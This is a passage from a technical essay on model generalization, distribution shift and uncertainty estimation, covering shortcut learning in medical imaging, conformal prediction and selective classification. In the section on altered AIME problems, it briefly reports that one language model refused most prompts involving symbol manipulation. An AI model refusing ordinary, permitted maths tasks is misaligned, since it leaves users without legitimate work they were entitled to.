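where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D₀ is the number of days that person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks reveal only this difference. With β = 0.3 and ten infectious days, the growth rate is 0.2 a day, and it is also 0.2 with β = 0.7 and two infectious days. Both versions fit the early data perfectly. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 4.5% in the second. Epidemiologists can choose between them by using other information, for example on how long patients stay infectious.

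D'Amour and colleagues then trained ten models on eye scans from the United States and India to detect diabetic retinopathy. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on images from the four camera types used in training and from a fifth type that was not. The models' accuracy varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test set, by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). A hospital with the fifth camera could not have used the standard test to tell which of the ten to choose.

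They found larger differences with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network for classifying photographs. The copies' average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary pictures and to 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

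The eye-scan test used only 287 images from the fifth camera, and none of the models was close to perfect. All 50 copies also shared most of the drop in performance on pixelated pictures, so the random starting values explain only a small part of it. The experiment still bears directly on the argument about perfection, because it shows that a test score measures only how well a model does on the training distribution. The model's behaviour elsewhere also depends on which of many equally good rules it has learned.

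### A classifier that reads the hospital's mark

Some rules that work perfectly in training have nothing to do with the disease. Suppose developers collect scans from a specialist hospital, where every patient is ill, and from a screening centre, where every patient is healthy. The specialist hospital prints a small square in the corner of its scans. The rules "diseased if there are red spots" and "diseased if there is a square" are both right about every scan, and a network may find the square easier to detect.

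A third clinic prints no squares, and 100 of its 1,000 patients are ill. The square rule calls everyone healthy, so its error rate is only 10%, but it misses every sick patient. Using the losses assigned earlier, the total loss is 1,000. If the specialist hospital opens a screening service for a similar population, the rule calls all 1,000 people there diseased and is wrong about 900 of them. On the training distribution, the same model could have given every answer 100% confidence and been perfectly calibrated.

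In that example, the developers could have got the rule about red spots by luck. But suppose some of the training scans are so blurred that the spots don't show. A model that uses only the spots has to guess on these scans, so only a model that uses the square can reach zero training error. Developers who choose the most accurate model will therefore choose the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as opposed to underspecification, because every model that does best in training shares the defect. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. In cases like these, a perfect score on held-out data is a reason to suspect the model.

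*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

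A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Part of its apparent skill came from recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of its X-rays and NIH in 1.2%, so sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either place. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left and right.

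To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues put together training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
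| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more useful the hospital was as a clue to pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on those from Indiana, which is good evidence that they were using that clue. The exact size of the losses is less certain, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The hospitals also had different rules for labelling X-rays, and Mount Sinai's rule was to label a patient as having pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

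The study also illustrates how loose the bound by Ben-David and colleagues can be, because two hospitals' X-rays can be easy to tell apart without being very different for the purpose of diagnosis. The network that recognises Mount Sinai's X-rays and a rule that always answers "no" disagree about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and almost none from NIH, so D is at least 99.9% for any hypothesis class that contains both. The bound would therefore allow a network with no errors at NIH to be wrong about nearly everyone at Mount Sinai. But the network that Zech and colleagues trained at NIH fell only from an AUC of 0.750 there to 0.695 at Mount Sinai.

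### Collecting ImageNet again

A smaller change can also lower accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave labellers the same instructions. The models' accuracy still fell by between 11 and 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%.

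The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest pictures they had collected, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracies. The results also gave little sign that years of competition had fitted the models to the old test pictures. That would have made later models lose more accuracy, since their developers had had more chances to tune them, but later models lost slightly less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

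On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to

1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

If this line extended to 100% on the old test, a model with that score would get about 91% on the new one. The corresponding line for CIFAR-10 gives about 96%. Both figures are extrapolations beyond any model in the study, and wrong labels make a score of 100% hard to interpret. They still suggest that in 2019 a perfect score on the old test would not have implied a perfect score on a close copy of it.

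### Language models on altered tests

Current language models are much closer to perfect on some tests. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing examination. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) say such near-perfect results are accelerating calls to use these models in clinics, and ask whether the models reason through problems or exploit patterns in their training data.

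Researchers can study this by altering the questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* presents medical questions on which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. OpenAI's o1 and other leading models of its time did poorly on them compared with physicians, although models had reached human-level accuracy on standard medical tests.

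Mathematics allows a cleaner test because each problem has one definite answer. If someone rewrites a problem without changing its meaning, the right answer stays the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that any loss of accuracy must then come from the model's fragility. Since only the inputs change, the rewriting couldn't reduce the accuracy of a model that was right on every possible input.

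*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 such changes to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. On average, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Some changes caused much larger losses. When the text of a problem ran down the page in a snaking pattern, Gemini's accuracy fell to 65% and Qwen3's to about 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, largely because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Refusals lower accuracy as much as wrong answers do, but they don't mislead the user.

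More ordinary changes cause smaller losses. *Brittlebench* (2026) varied the prompts for six multiple-choice tests with changes such as typing errors, extra spaces and paraphrases. The average loss ranged from 0.4% to 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.8% to 9.3% for GPT-5, depending on the kind of change.

Some alterations do change the right answer. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple alterations, which keep the solution method, from hard ones, which require a different, more difficult method. A shortcut that works on the original problem also works after a simple alteration but fails after a hard one, much as the square in the corner of the scan fails in a new clinic. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested six open models on altered school problems in Bangla. When the alteration mainly affected the wording, the best model got 89.8% right. On an alteration called "critical thinking", the best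 got 31.8% and the worst 6.6%. In GSM-Plus, the English test it builds on, this alteration removes a fact needed for the solution, so the right response is that the problem has no answer, which is close to a new class for a model trained on solvable problems.

These studies show that the models get some inputs wrong even when no one searches for inputs designed to cause errors. They don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. Few people type a mathematics problem in a snaking pattern, and a loss of 3% on artificial changes could mean a much smaller loss, or none, on the questions users ask.

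### Does broader training remove the problem?

Someone could reply that developers should train on scans from every make of camera and every kind of patient. The clinic's scans would then all be possible under the training distribution, and zero error in training would carry over as long as the rule stayed the same. If something changed, the developers could retrain.

There is good evidence that broader training helps. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on 300 million pictures. Its accuracy on ObjectNet was 52%, compared with 26% for ResNet-50, and two copies gave different answers for 25% of the pictures instead of 51%. Larger language models are also more robust. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mathematical errors in worked solutions and had models continue them. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B, lost 56% and 58% of their accuracy,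 while GPT-5.2 lost 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none.

In the X-ray study, the network that Zech and colleagues trained at two hospitals had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained at one hospital. Adding a second hospital probably helped, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. But it also let the network use the difference between the hospitals as a clue, which raised its AUC at the training hospitals by much more. The gap between AUC at the training hospitals and in Indiana was 0.116, compared with at most 0.046 for the networks trained at one hospital. A developer who looked only at results from the two training hospitals would have overestimated the benefit of adding the second.

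Retraining works on the remaining gap. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that gives a weight α to its error on labelled examples from the clinic and 1 − α to its error on the old examples. This weighted error then differs from the error in the clinic by at most

(1 − α) × (D + λ)

If D + λ is 10 percentage points, giving the two sources equal weight reduces the possible gap to 5 points. Using only the clinic's examples removes it, but leaves developers with fewer examples, so they again face the problem of finite data.

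Retraining also takes time. Suppose a clinic that sees 50 patients a day buys a new camera, which reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 70%. If the developers need 500 labelled scans to retrain the model, collecting them will take ten days, and the old model will misdiagnose about 150 of the 500 patients seen in that time. Until then, the clinic could use an uncertainty estimate to pick out the doubtful cases, if the estimate still worked on scans from the new camera.

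Patients can change even within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the original collection and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which continued eleven months longer. The two periods overlap, so time may explain only part of the difference.

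Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco, where it encountered no snow. If the engineers plan to use it in Boston, they can prepare for winter. Rudner and Toner think such foreseeable changes are fairly easy to manage, but that in most cases nobody can know in advance what a system will encounter. Broader training data can't help at all with a rule that changes after training, such as next year's definition of a disease, which past scans can't contain.

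So the reply succeeds for tasks with limited inputs and a fixed rule. An addition program that is right about every pair of numbers will be right wherever people use it. For eye scans, broad training makes errors rarer and retraining corrects some of them later, but neither guarantees that a model with no errors in training will make none in every future clinic.

### When every confidence is 100%

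Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, consider a classifier whose probabilities match the training distribution exactly. They point out that even then, measuring how much the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution requires labelled data from deployment. They suggest instead calculating how much the distribution could change before the model's answer to a given input would change.

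One version of their measure mixes the training distribution with a small share of any other distribution, and finds the smallest share that could overturn the answer. It equals

Δ / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the probability of this input together with the model's answer, minus its probability together with the next most likely answer. Suppose that 20% of training patients have a clear scan of a common type and that all of them are healthy. Δ is 0.2, so about 17% of the distribution would have to change before "healthy" stopped being the likelier answer. Suppose that another type of scan occurs in only 0.1% of patients, who are also all healthy. A change of about 0.1% could then overturn the answer.

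The model is 100% confident in both answers, and both are always right on the training distribution. A doctor with a new camera would still have more reason to check the patient with the rare scan. The measure could help her decide which patients to check first, but it can't replace p in the table of costs because it isn't a probability that the answer is right.

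## Whether uncertainty estimates fail for the same reasons as the model

A sceptic can accept that finite data, ambiguous tasks and changing conditions keep a model from being perfect, yet doubt that uncertainty estimates are the remedy. The estimate usually comes from the same network, trained on the same scans, so it can go wrong for the same reasons. It may also go wrong for the very patients whose doctors need it, since a training set with no scans like theirs provides no evidence of how often the model misreads such scans.

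When there are only two possible diagnoses, a perfect uncertainty estimate is as hard to get as a perfect model. Suppose an estimate always showed whether the classifier's answer was right. Whenever it showed a mistake, the doctor could switch to the other diagnosis, and she would never be wrong. Anyone who could train such an estimate could therefore build a perfect classifier, so data that aren't enough to train a perfect classifier aren't enough to train the estimate either.

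If the scan doesn't settle the diagnosis, the best possible estimate is the exact probability of disease, and finite data can't guarantee that the model will find it. If 70 out of 100 patients with the same smudge are ill, the true share could easily be anywhere from 60% to 78%. For most scans, the developers don't have even one other patient with the same scan.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a definition that shows how circular a model's own estimate is. The uncertainty is the loss that someone would expect if they trusted the model's probabilities and took the best action according to them:

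uncertainty = E[ loss(a\*, Y) ]

Here a\* is the best action, and the average is over answers Y drawn from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives a patient a 1% chance of disease, the best action under the losses used earlier is to answer "healthy", and the uncertainty is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if 30% of such patients were ill, because the calculation uses only the model's probabilities. The same paper used small simulations to test a popular estimate of how much of a model's uncertainty more data would remove. The estimate was often far off when the model had few examples, and improved with more.

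### How each kind of estimate can go wrong

Rudner and Toner write that a model that seems well calibrated is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ in important ways from its training data. They find a weakness in each of the main methods for estimating uncertainty.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. If the models disagree about a scan, the ensemble's uncertainty is high. This often works well, but the models may all give the same wrong answer. If ten networks have all learned to detect a disease by looking for the square that a specialist hospital prints on its scans, they will agree that every patient at a clinic that prints no squares is healthy, including those with the disease.

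Bayesian methods weight each rule by how well it fits the data and what the developers assumed beforehand, then combine the rules' predictions using those weights. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a modern neural network, and the approximations lose its guarantees. Another limitation is that in the standard calculation a new scan doesn't change the weights, however strange the scan is (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025, *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*).

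Developers can also train a model to be uncertain about examples from outside its task, such as photographs of unrelated objects or deliberately damaged scans. But they can include only the kinds of unusual examples they have thought of, and another hospital's equipment may produce others.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to measure how far a new scan is from the training data and refer the patient if the distance is large. Slavutsky and Blei object that unfamiliar inputs aren't always the ones a model gets wrong. For example, the earlier program diagnoses eyes by a cut-off on a single reading. Suppose the readings in the clinic are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

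If the training readings all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, on both sides of the cut-off, the model will locate the cut-off accurately and be right about nearly everyone. A system that refers every patient whose reading is outside the training range would refer 80% of patients, almost all of them needlessly. If the training readings all lie below 0.2 or above 0.8, the cut-off could be anywhere in between, so it is sensible to refer the 60% of patients whose readings fall in that gap. Slavutsky and Blei therefore propose a method that learns which changes matter by simulating them with small samples of the training data. They report that it gives better estimates than existing methods, but it relies on old data to predict which new data will cause errors.

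Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The algorithm is trained only on familiar classes. It then has to classify new examples of those classes correctly and label any other input "none of these", whatever it is. They proved that this is impossible in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same.

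For example, suppose a dark patch appears in 1% of healthy eyes and in every eye with a tumour, and the training set has no tumours. At a screening centre where one patient in 10,000 has a tumour, about 99% of patients with a dark patch are healthy, so the best answer is "healthy". At a cancer hospital where half the patients have tumours, about 99% of patients with a dark patch have a tumour, so the best answer is "none of these". The training data are the same in both cases, so a model can't learn from them which answer to give.

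Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, it can do so when there are finitely many possible inputs, none is both familiar and unfamiliar, and the hypothesis class includes practically every rule. An algorithm could then flag every input that didn't occur in training. With enough training data it would stop flagging familiar inputs, but for eye scans it would flag almost every patient, because almost every scan is new.

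### Confidence on damaged pictures

These arguments show that estimates can fail, but not how often they do. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on pictures damaged in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. A model that is 90% confident and right 80% of the time has a gap of 10 percentage points.

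The table shows the median gap over all the kinds and levels of damage, and the gap that the worst quarter exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

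Temperature scaling scales a network's scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on undamaged pictures but much less well on badly damaged ones. In a test on predicting ad clicks, when some of the inputs were scrambled, its probabilities were worse than the unadjusted ones.

The estimates got worse along with the answers for every method, which partly supports the sceptic, but they did so at very different rates. An ensemble kept the calibration gap on ImageNet to about a third of a single network's, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Extra parameters alone don't explain the advantage, because wider single networks were no better calibrated under moderate or severe damage.

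Inputs from new classes were harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and then added DNA from 60 other classes to the test. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds for any model, however bad, and for a limited amount of data. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe the version that needs the least computation:

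1. The developers train a model on some of the labelled scans and keep the rest as a calibration set.
2. They give each calibration scan a score for how badly the model did on it, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. For a new scan, they calculate the score that each possible label would have, and put every label whose score is at or below a threshold into the prediction set.

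If the target is 1 − α and there are m calibration scans, the threshold is the kth smallest calibration score, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. With 99 scans and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.65, the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 35%. A patient with an 80% chance of being healthy gets a set containing only "healthy". A patient with a 60% chance gets a set with both labels, and the clinic can treat that as a reason to refer her.

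If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 calibration patients, the score of her right label is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the right label is in her set. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 patients wouldn't change the probability of the data.

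A new camera or a different population breaks this condition. Rudner and Toner add that people often can't detect that it has failed. For that case, Simeone and Romano give a weaker guarantee, from a 2023 paper by Barber, Candès and colleagues. If the examples are independent, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢ dᵢ

In this formula, coverage means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, not the share of inputs that a model answers. The weight of calibration scan i is wᵢ, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the source of that scan and the source of the new patient. This distance is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two sources.

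Suppose that 200 of 400 calibration scans come from an old camera at a distance of 0.10 and 200 from the current camera at a distance of zero. With equal weights, the average distance is 0.05. If the target is 90%, the guarantee falls to

0.90 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.80

so at least 80% of the sets will contain the right diagnosis. The clinic can improve on this by giving each old scan a quarter of the weight of a new one. The average distance is then 0.02, and the guarantee is 86%. Using only the new scans would restore the full 90%, though with half as much data to set the threshold. If all the calibration scans were at a distance of 0.45 or more, the formula would guarantee nothing.

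The distances cover both scans and diagnoses, so a clinic can't measure them from unlabelled scans alone. The formula also gives only a lower limit on coverage. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* that a change in the mix of patients can push coverage above the target as well as below it. Suppose the sets miss the right diagnosis for 4% of patients with clear scans and 28% of those with cataracts. If a quarter of the calibration patients have cataracts, the sets miss 10% overall, as intended. They miss 22% in a clinic where three-quarters of patients have cataracts, and only 4% in one where nobody does. For the clinic with many cataracts, the distance is at least 0.5, so the formula guarantees nothing even though the actual coverage is 78%.

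To correct for changes in the mix of patient groups, Wang and colleagues train a second model to estimate which group each new patient belongs to, and give more weight to calibration patients from that group. In their tests on images and language models, this kept coverage close to the target where the standard method missed it. The guarantee depends on the second model's estimates, although they need to be right only on average for each possible mix of patients. The guarantee also applies only to new mixtures of groups that were in the calibration set.

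### Engineering models outside their range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, preprint, October 2026) tests newer methods on more realistic changes. It compares 12 methods on seven public datasets. The models predict a number, such as the strength of concrete, and each gives an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

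The researchers tested every method under three conditions. First, they used new data from the same source as the training data. Next, they used data that overlapped with the training range but leaned towards one end of it. Finally, under severe shift, they trained on concrete up to 28 days old and tested on older concrete, or trained on cooler days at a power plant and tested on the hottest ones. In two of the seven datasets, the severe shift was a change of regime instead, such as a new kind of fault in a jet engine. The table gives the average share of true values inside the intervals for five of the methods:

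| Method | Same source | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Standard conformal prediction, using decision trees | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| NGBoost, which uses trees to predict a mean and a spread | 88% | 81% | 40% |
| Weighted conformal prediction, which can abstain | 96% | 95% | 88% of the cases it answered |

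Coverage also fell most where the models' errors grew most (rank correlation 0.74), which is close to what the sceptic predicts.

The reasons differ between methods. Decision trees give the same prediction for every input beyond the edge of the training data. The researchers trained models on buildings with windows covering up to 25% of the floor area and tested them on buildings with 40%. On average, two tree-based methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value for 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Their intervals didn't shift upward either, and contained the true value for at most 4% of the buildings. Conformal calibration couldn't fix this because it adjusted the width of the intervals using errors on buildings the models predicted well.

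A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. Its intervals widen away from the data, but how much they widen depends on the developers' assumptions. In one test on ship turbines, its intervals contained every true value because they were twice as wide as the range of possible results. After the researchers tuned its settings on the training data, the intervals in that test contained 80% of the true values. Across all methods, how much tuning helped on the training data was almost unrelated to how much it helped under severe shift.

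The ensemble's 95% intervals were too narrow, covering only 60% of the true values, but they tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a typical rank correlation of 0.65 even under severe shift. An engineer could therefore have used the widths to choose which predictions to check first.

Weighted conformal prediction compares new inputs with the calibration data and abstains if too few calibration examples are relevant. Under severe shift, it abstained on 85% of cases overall and on 98% in the five datasets where the new inputs lay beyond the training range. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, because the calibration data contain no information about errors there. For older concrete, however, the method answered only 3% of cases, and a third of those intervals still missed the true value.

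A change in the relation between inputs and output is harder to detect than a change in the inputs themselves. In winter, the readings of a cheap air-pollution sensor in an Italian city stayed within almost the same ranges as before, but their relation to the real carbon monoxide level had changed. Weighted conformal prediction still gave intervals for 32% of the winter cases. These happened to contain the true level 95% of the time, but the method no longer guaranteed that coverage.

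The evidence comes from just seven datasets, and only the pollution sensor provides a test in real use over time. The models were also small and trained on at most 3,000 examples. The trees' failures follow from how trees work, so they should occur on other data too, but the exact percentages could be quite different.

### Answering only where every rule agrees

A doctor who wants to correct every mistake by switching the diagnosis needs an estimate that flags exactly the wrong answers. If the doctor refers flagged patients instead, an estimate that flags every wrong answer and some right ones is enough to prevent every mistake. The proof that a perfect estimate would give a perfect classifier doesn't apply to this kind of estimate, because switching all the flagged answers would make the right ones wrong.

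Finite data can provide such an estimate in the cut-off example, where the training data leave a gap between 0.48 and 0.53. The model can output "healthy" up to 0.48 and "diseased" from 0.53, and abstain in between. Every cut-off that fits the training data, including the true one, gives the same results outside the gap. The model therefore makes no mistakes, although the developers still don't know the true cut-off.

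This holds in any clinic where the same rule applies, whatever its mix of patients. The mix affects only how often the model abstains, so a change in the inputs that would have caused mistakes now causes referrals instead. The model refers 5% of patients if readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 40% if that share of a clinic's patients have readings in the gap.

Avoiding every mistake isn't always the cheapest policy. Suppose that the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap. The probability of disease then rises steadily from 0 at a reading of 0.48 to 1 at 0.53. At the costs used earlier, the results for 1,000 patients with evenly spread readings are:

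| Policy | Missed disease | False alarms | Referrals | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer, with a cut-off at 0.505 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0 | 68.8 |
| Refer everyone in the gap | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25.0 |
| Refer only from 0.4825 to 0.505 | 0.06 | 6.25 | 22.5 | 18.1 |

The last policy has the lowest loss because false alarms add little to it. But it requires a probability for each possible position of the cut-off, while referring everyone in the gap assumes only that the rule is a cut-off.

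### Learning with "I don't know"

*Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) studies this kind of learning. A learner is reliable if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "I don't know", and useful if it rarely gives that reply. Rivest and Sloan assumed that the right rule is in the hypothesis class and that the training labels are correct. Usefulness also requires new examples to come from the training distribution. In the cut-off example, a model trained on 4,000 evenly spread examples gives an answer for about 99.95% of patients on average.

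The *Knows What It Knows* framework (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption about where new examples come from, so inputs can arrive in any order, even one that an opponent chooses. Each time the learner replies "I don't know", it receives the right answer or a noisy observation of it. The learner must limit how many times it gives this reply and, with high probability, be accurate whenever it answers.

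With the four possible cut-offs for red spots, each "I don't know" rules out at least one, so the learner needs to say it at most three times. But if the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, an opponent can keep choosing readings within the range not yet ruled out, and the learner may have to say "I don't know" any number of times.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) assumed a fixed distribution and asked what share of cases a model can answer if it must never be wrong. They showed that the best strategy is to answer exactly when all the rules in the hypothesis class that fit the data agree. If two of those rules disagree about a case, either could be right, so any answer might be a mistake. The share of cases the model can answer approaches 100% with enough data if the hypothesis class is finite, but it can be zero for some infinite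 classes.

A small change to the cut-off example shows how that can happen. Suppose an eye is diseased if its reading falls within some single range, which may be very narrow, and all 200 training patients are healthy. Any new reading lies in some range that contains none of the training readings, and that could be the diseased range. The model therefore can't rule out disease, and has to abstain on everyone whose exact reading wasn't in the training set. A model that always answered "healthy" would probably be right about at least 98% of patients from the same source, but there would be no guarantee that it was right about any particular patient.

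*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that avoids this problem but allows a few mistakes. The algorithm takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test examples, which can come from anywhere. It first finds a rule that fits the training data. It then looks for another rule in the class that also fits the training data but disagrees with the first on many of the test examples, and abstains on the examples where the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule remains.

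In the example with a diseased range, suppose the first rule is that everyone is healthy, and 300 of 1,000 new patients have readings between 0.700 and 0.702, a range that contains no training readings. The rule "diseased from 0.700 to 0.702" also fits the training data, so the algorithm refers those 300 patients. If the other 700 have readings spread like those in training, any range that contains no training readings includes only a few of these patients, and the algorithm can answer "healthy" for nearly all of them.

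Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the algorithm makes few mistakes on the test batch and abstains on few examples from the training distribution. The guarantee in this form requires that the hypothesis class have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and that a single rule in the class be right for both the training and test examples. There is no fixed limit on how often the algorithm abstains on unfamiliar inputs, so if the whole batch is unlike the training data, it may abstain on every example.

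These guarantees depend on a hypothesis class that suits the task. Suppose very low readings also indicate disease, but no training patient had one. Every cut-off between 0.48 and 0.53 classifies a reading of 0.05 as healthy, so they all agree and the model gives a wrong answer. The same happens if the rule changes after training. Wrong labels can also cause the strict methods to make errors. If the true cut-off is 0.52 and someone labels a healthy eye at 0.51 as diseased, the gap appears to end at 0.51, and the model will wrongly call an eye at 0.515 diseased.

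### When an imperfect estimate helps

Nobody can guarantee a perfect uncertainty estimate for eye scans, because no one has a manageable list of rules that is sure to include the right one. An imperfect estimate can still be useful. Rudner and Toner, who are cautious about every method, accept that methods designed to improve uncertainty estimates do so in most settings.

How much an uncertainty estimate helps depends on how people use it, and an estimate with the wrong probabilities can still be useful for ranking cases. Suppose a clinic has a new camera and the model calls 1,000 patients healthy. For the 100 it is least sure about, it gives a 2% chance of disease, but the true figure is 8%. If the clinic takes the 2% literally, it sends all 100 home, because referral only becomes worthwhile at 5%. Eight of them are ill, and missing them costs 80. If the clinic instead always refers the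 tenth of patients the model is least sure about, the cost is 50.

If the ranking were unrelated to the mistakes, those 100 patients would be no more likely to be ill than the rest. With a 1% rate of disease, the clinic would pay 50 for referrals to avoid an expected loss of 10. The ensemble's ranking remained informative under severe shift in the engineering tests, but the ranking from the tree-based intervals lost most of its value.

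An estimate based on disagreement between rules can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. For that, a clinic needs evidence from outside the model. Lawal and colleagues suggest using known physical limits on the answer or a few labelled measurements from the new conditions. Even a few measurements can expose a large failure. If a new camera has reduced the model's accuracy to 70%, the chance that it is right about all of 20 randomly chosen patients is less than one in a thousand.

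It makes sense to refer a patient when the model's confidence is low, as long as lower confidence tends to mean more errors. After the clinic changes its camera, however, high confidence is a much weaker reason to skip the check on 20 patients, because the model's confidence may be just as high on scans it now misreads.

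## Whether anyone could know that a model is perfect

Suppose training has produced a classifier that will be right about every patient a clinic ever sees. The doctors could ignore its uncertainty estimates and lose nothing. But today they can't tell it apart from one that will misread a scan next month. To have a good reason for dropping the estimates, they would need to know which one they have, and the obvious way to find out is to test it.

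### The rule of three

If a model's true error rate is r and the developers test it on n independent cases, the chance that it makes no errors is

(1 − r)ⁿ

How large could r be before a clean result became surprising, say less than 5% likely? Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = −3.00. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no errors in n tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would pass all n tests less than one time in 20. They call this the rule of three.

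After 10,000 tests without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, that allows up to 300 errors a day, though there may be none. Lowering the limit to one error a day takes three million error-free tests, and lowering it to one a year takes about 1.1 billion.

These figures assume a good test. If the 10,000 scans are ten near-identical pictures of each of 1,000 patients, n is closer to 1,000 and the limit closer to 0.3%. And if a company trains 100 models that all have an error rate of 0.03%, about five of them will pass by luck, and the company will sell one of those. Wrong labels can also make a perfect model seem to err, as on the flawed tests described earlier.

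### 275 million miles

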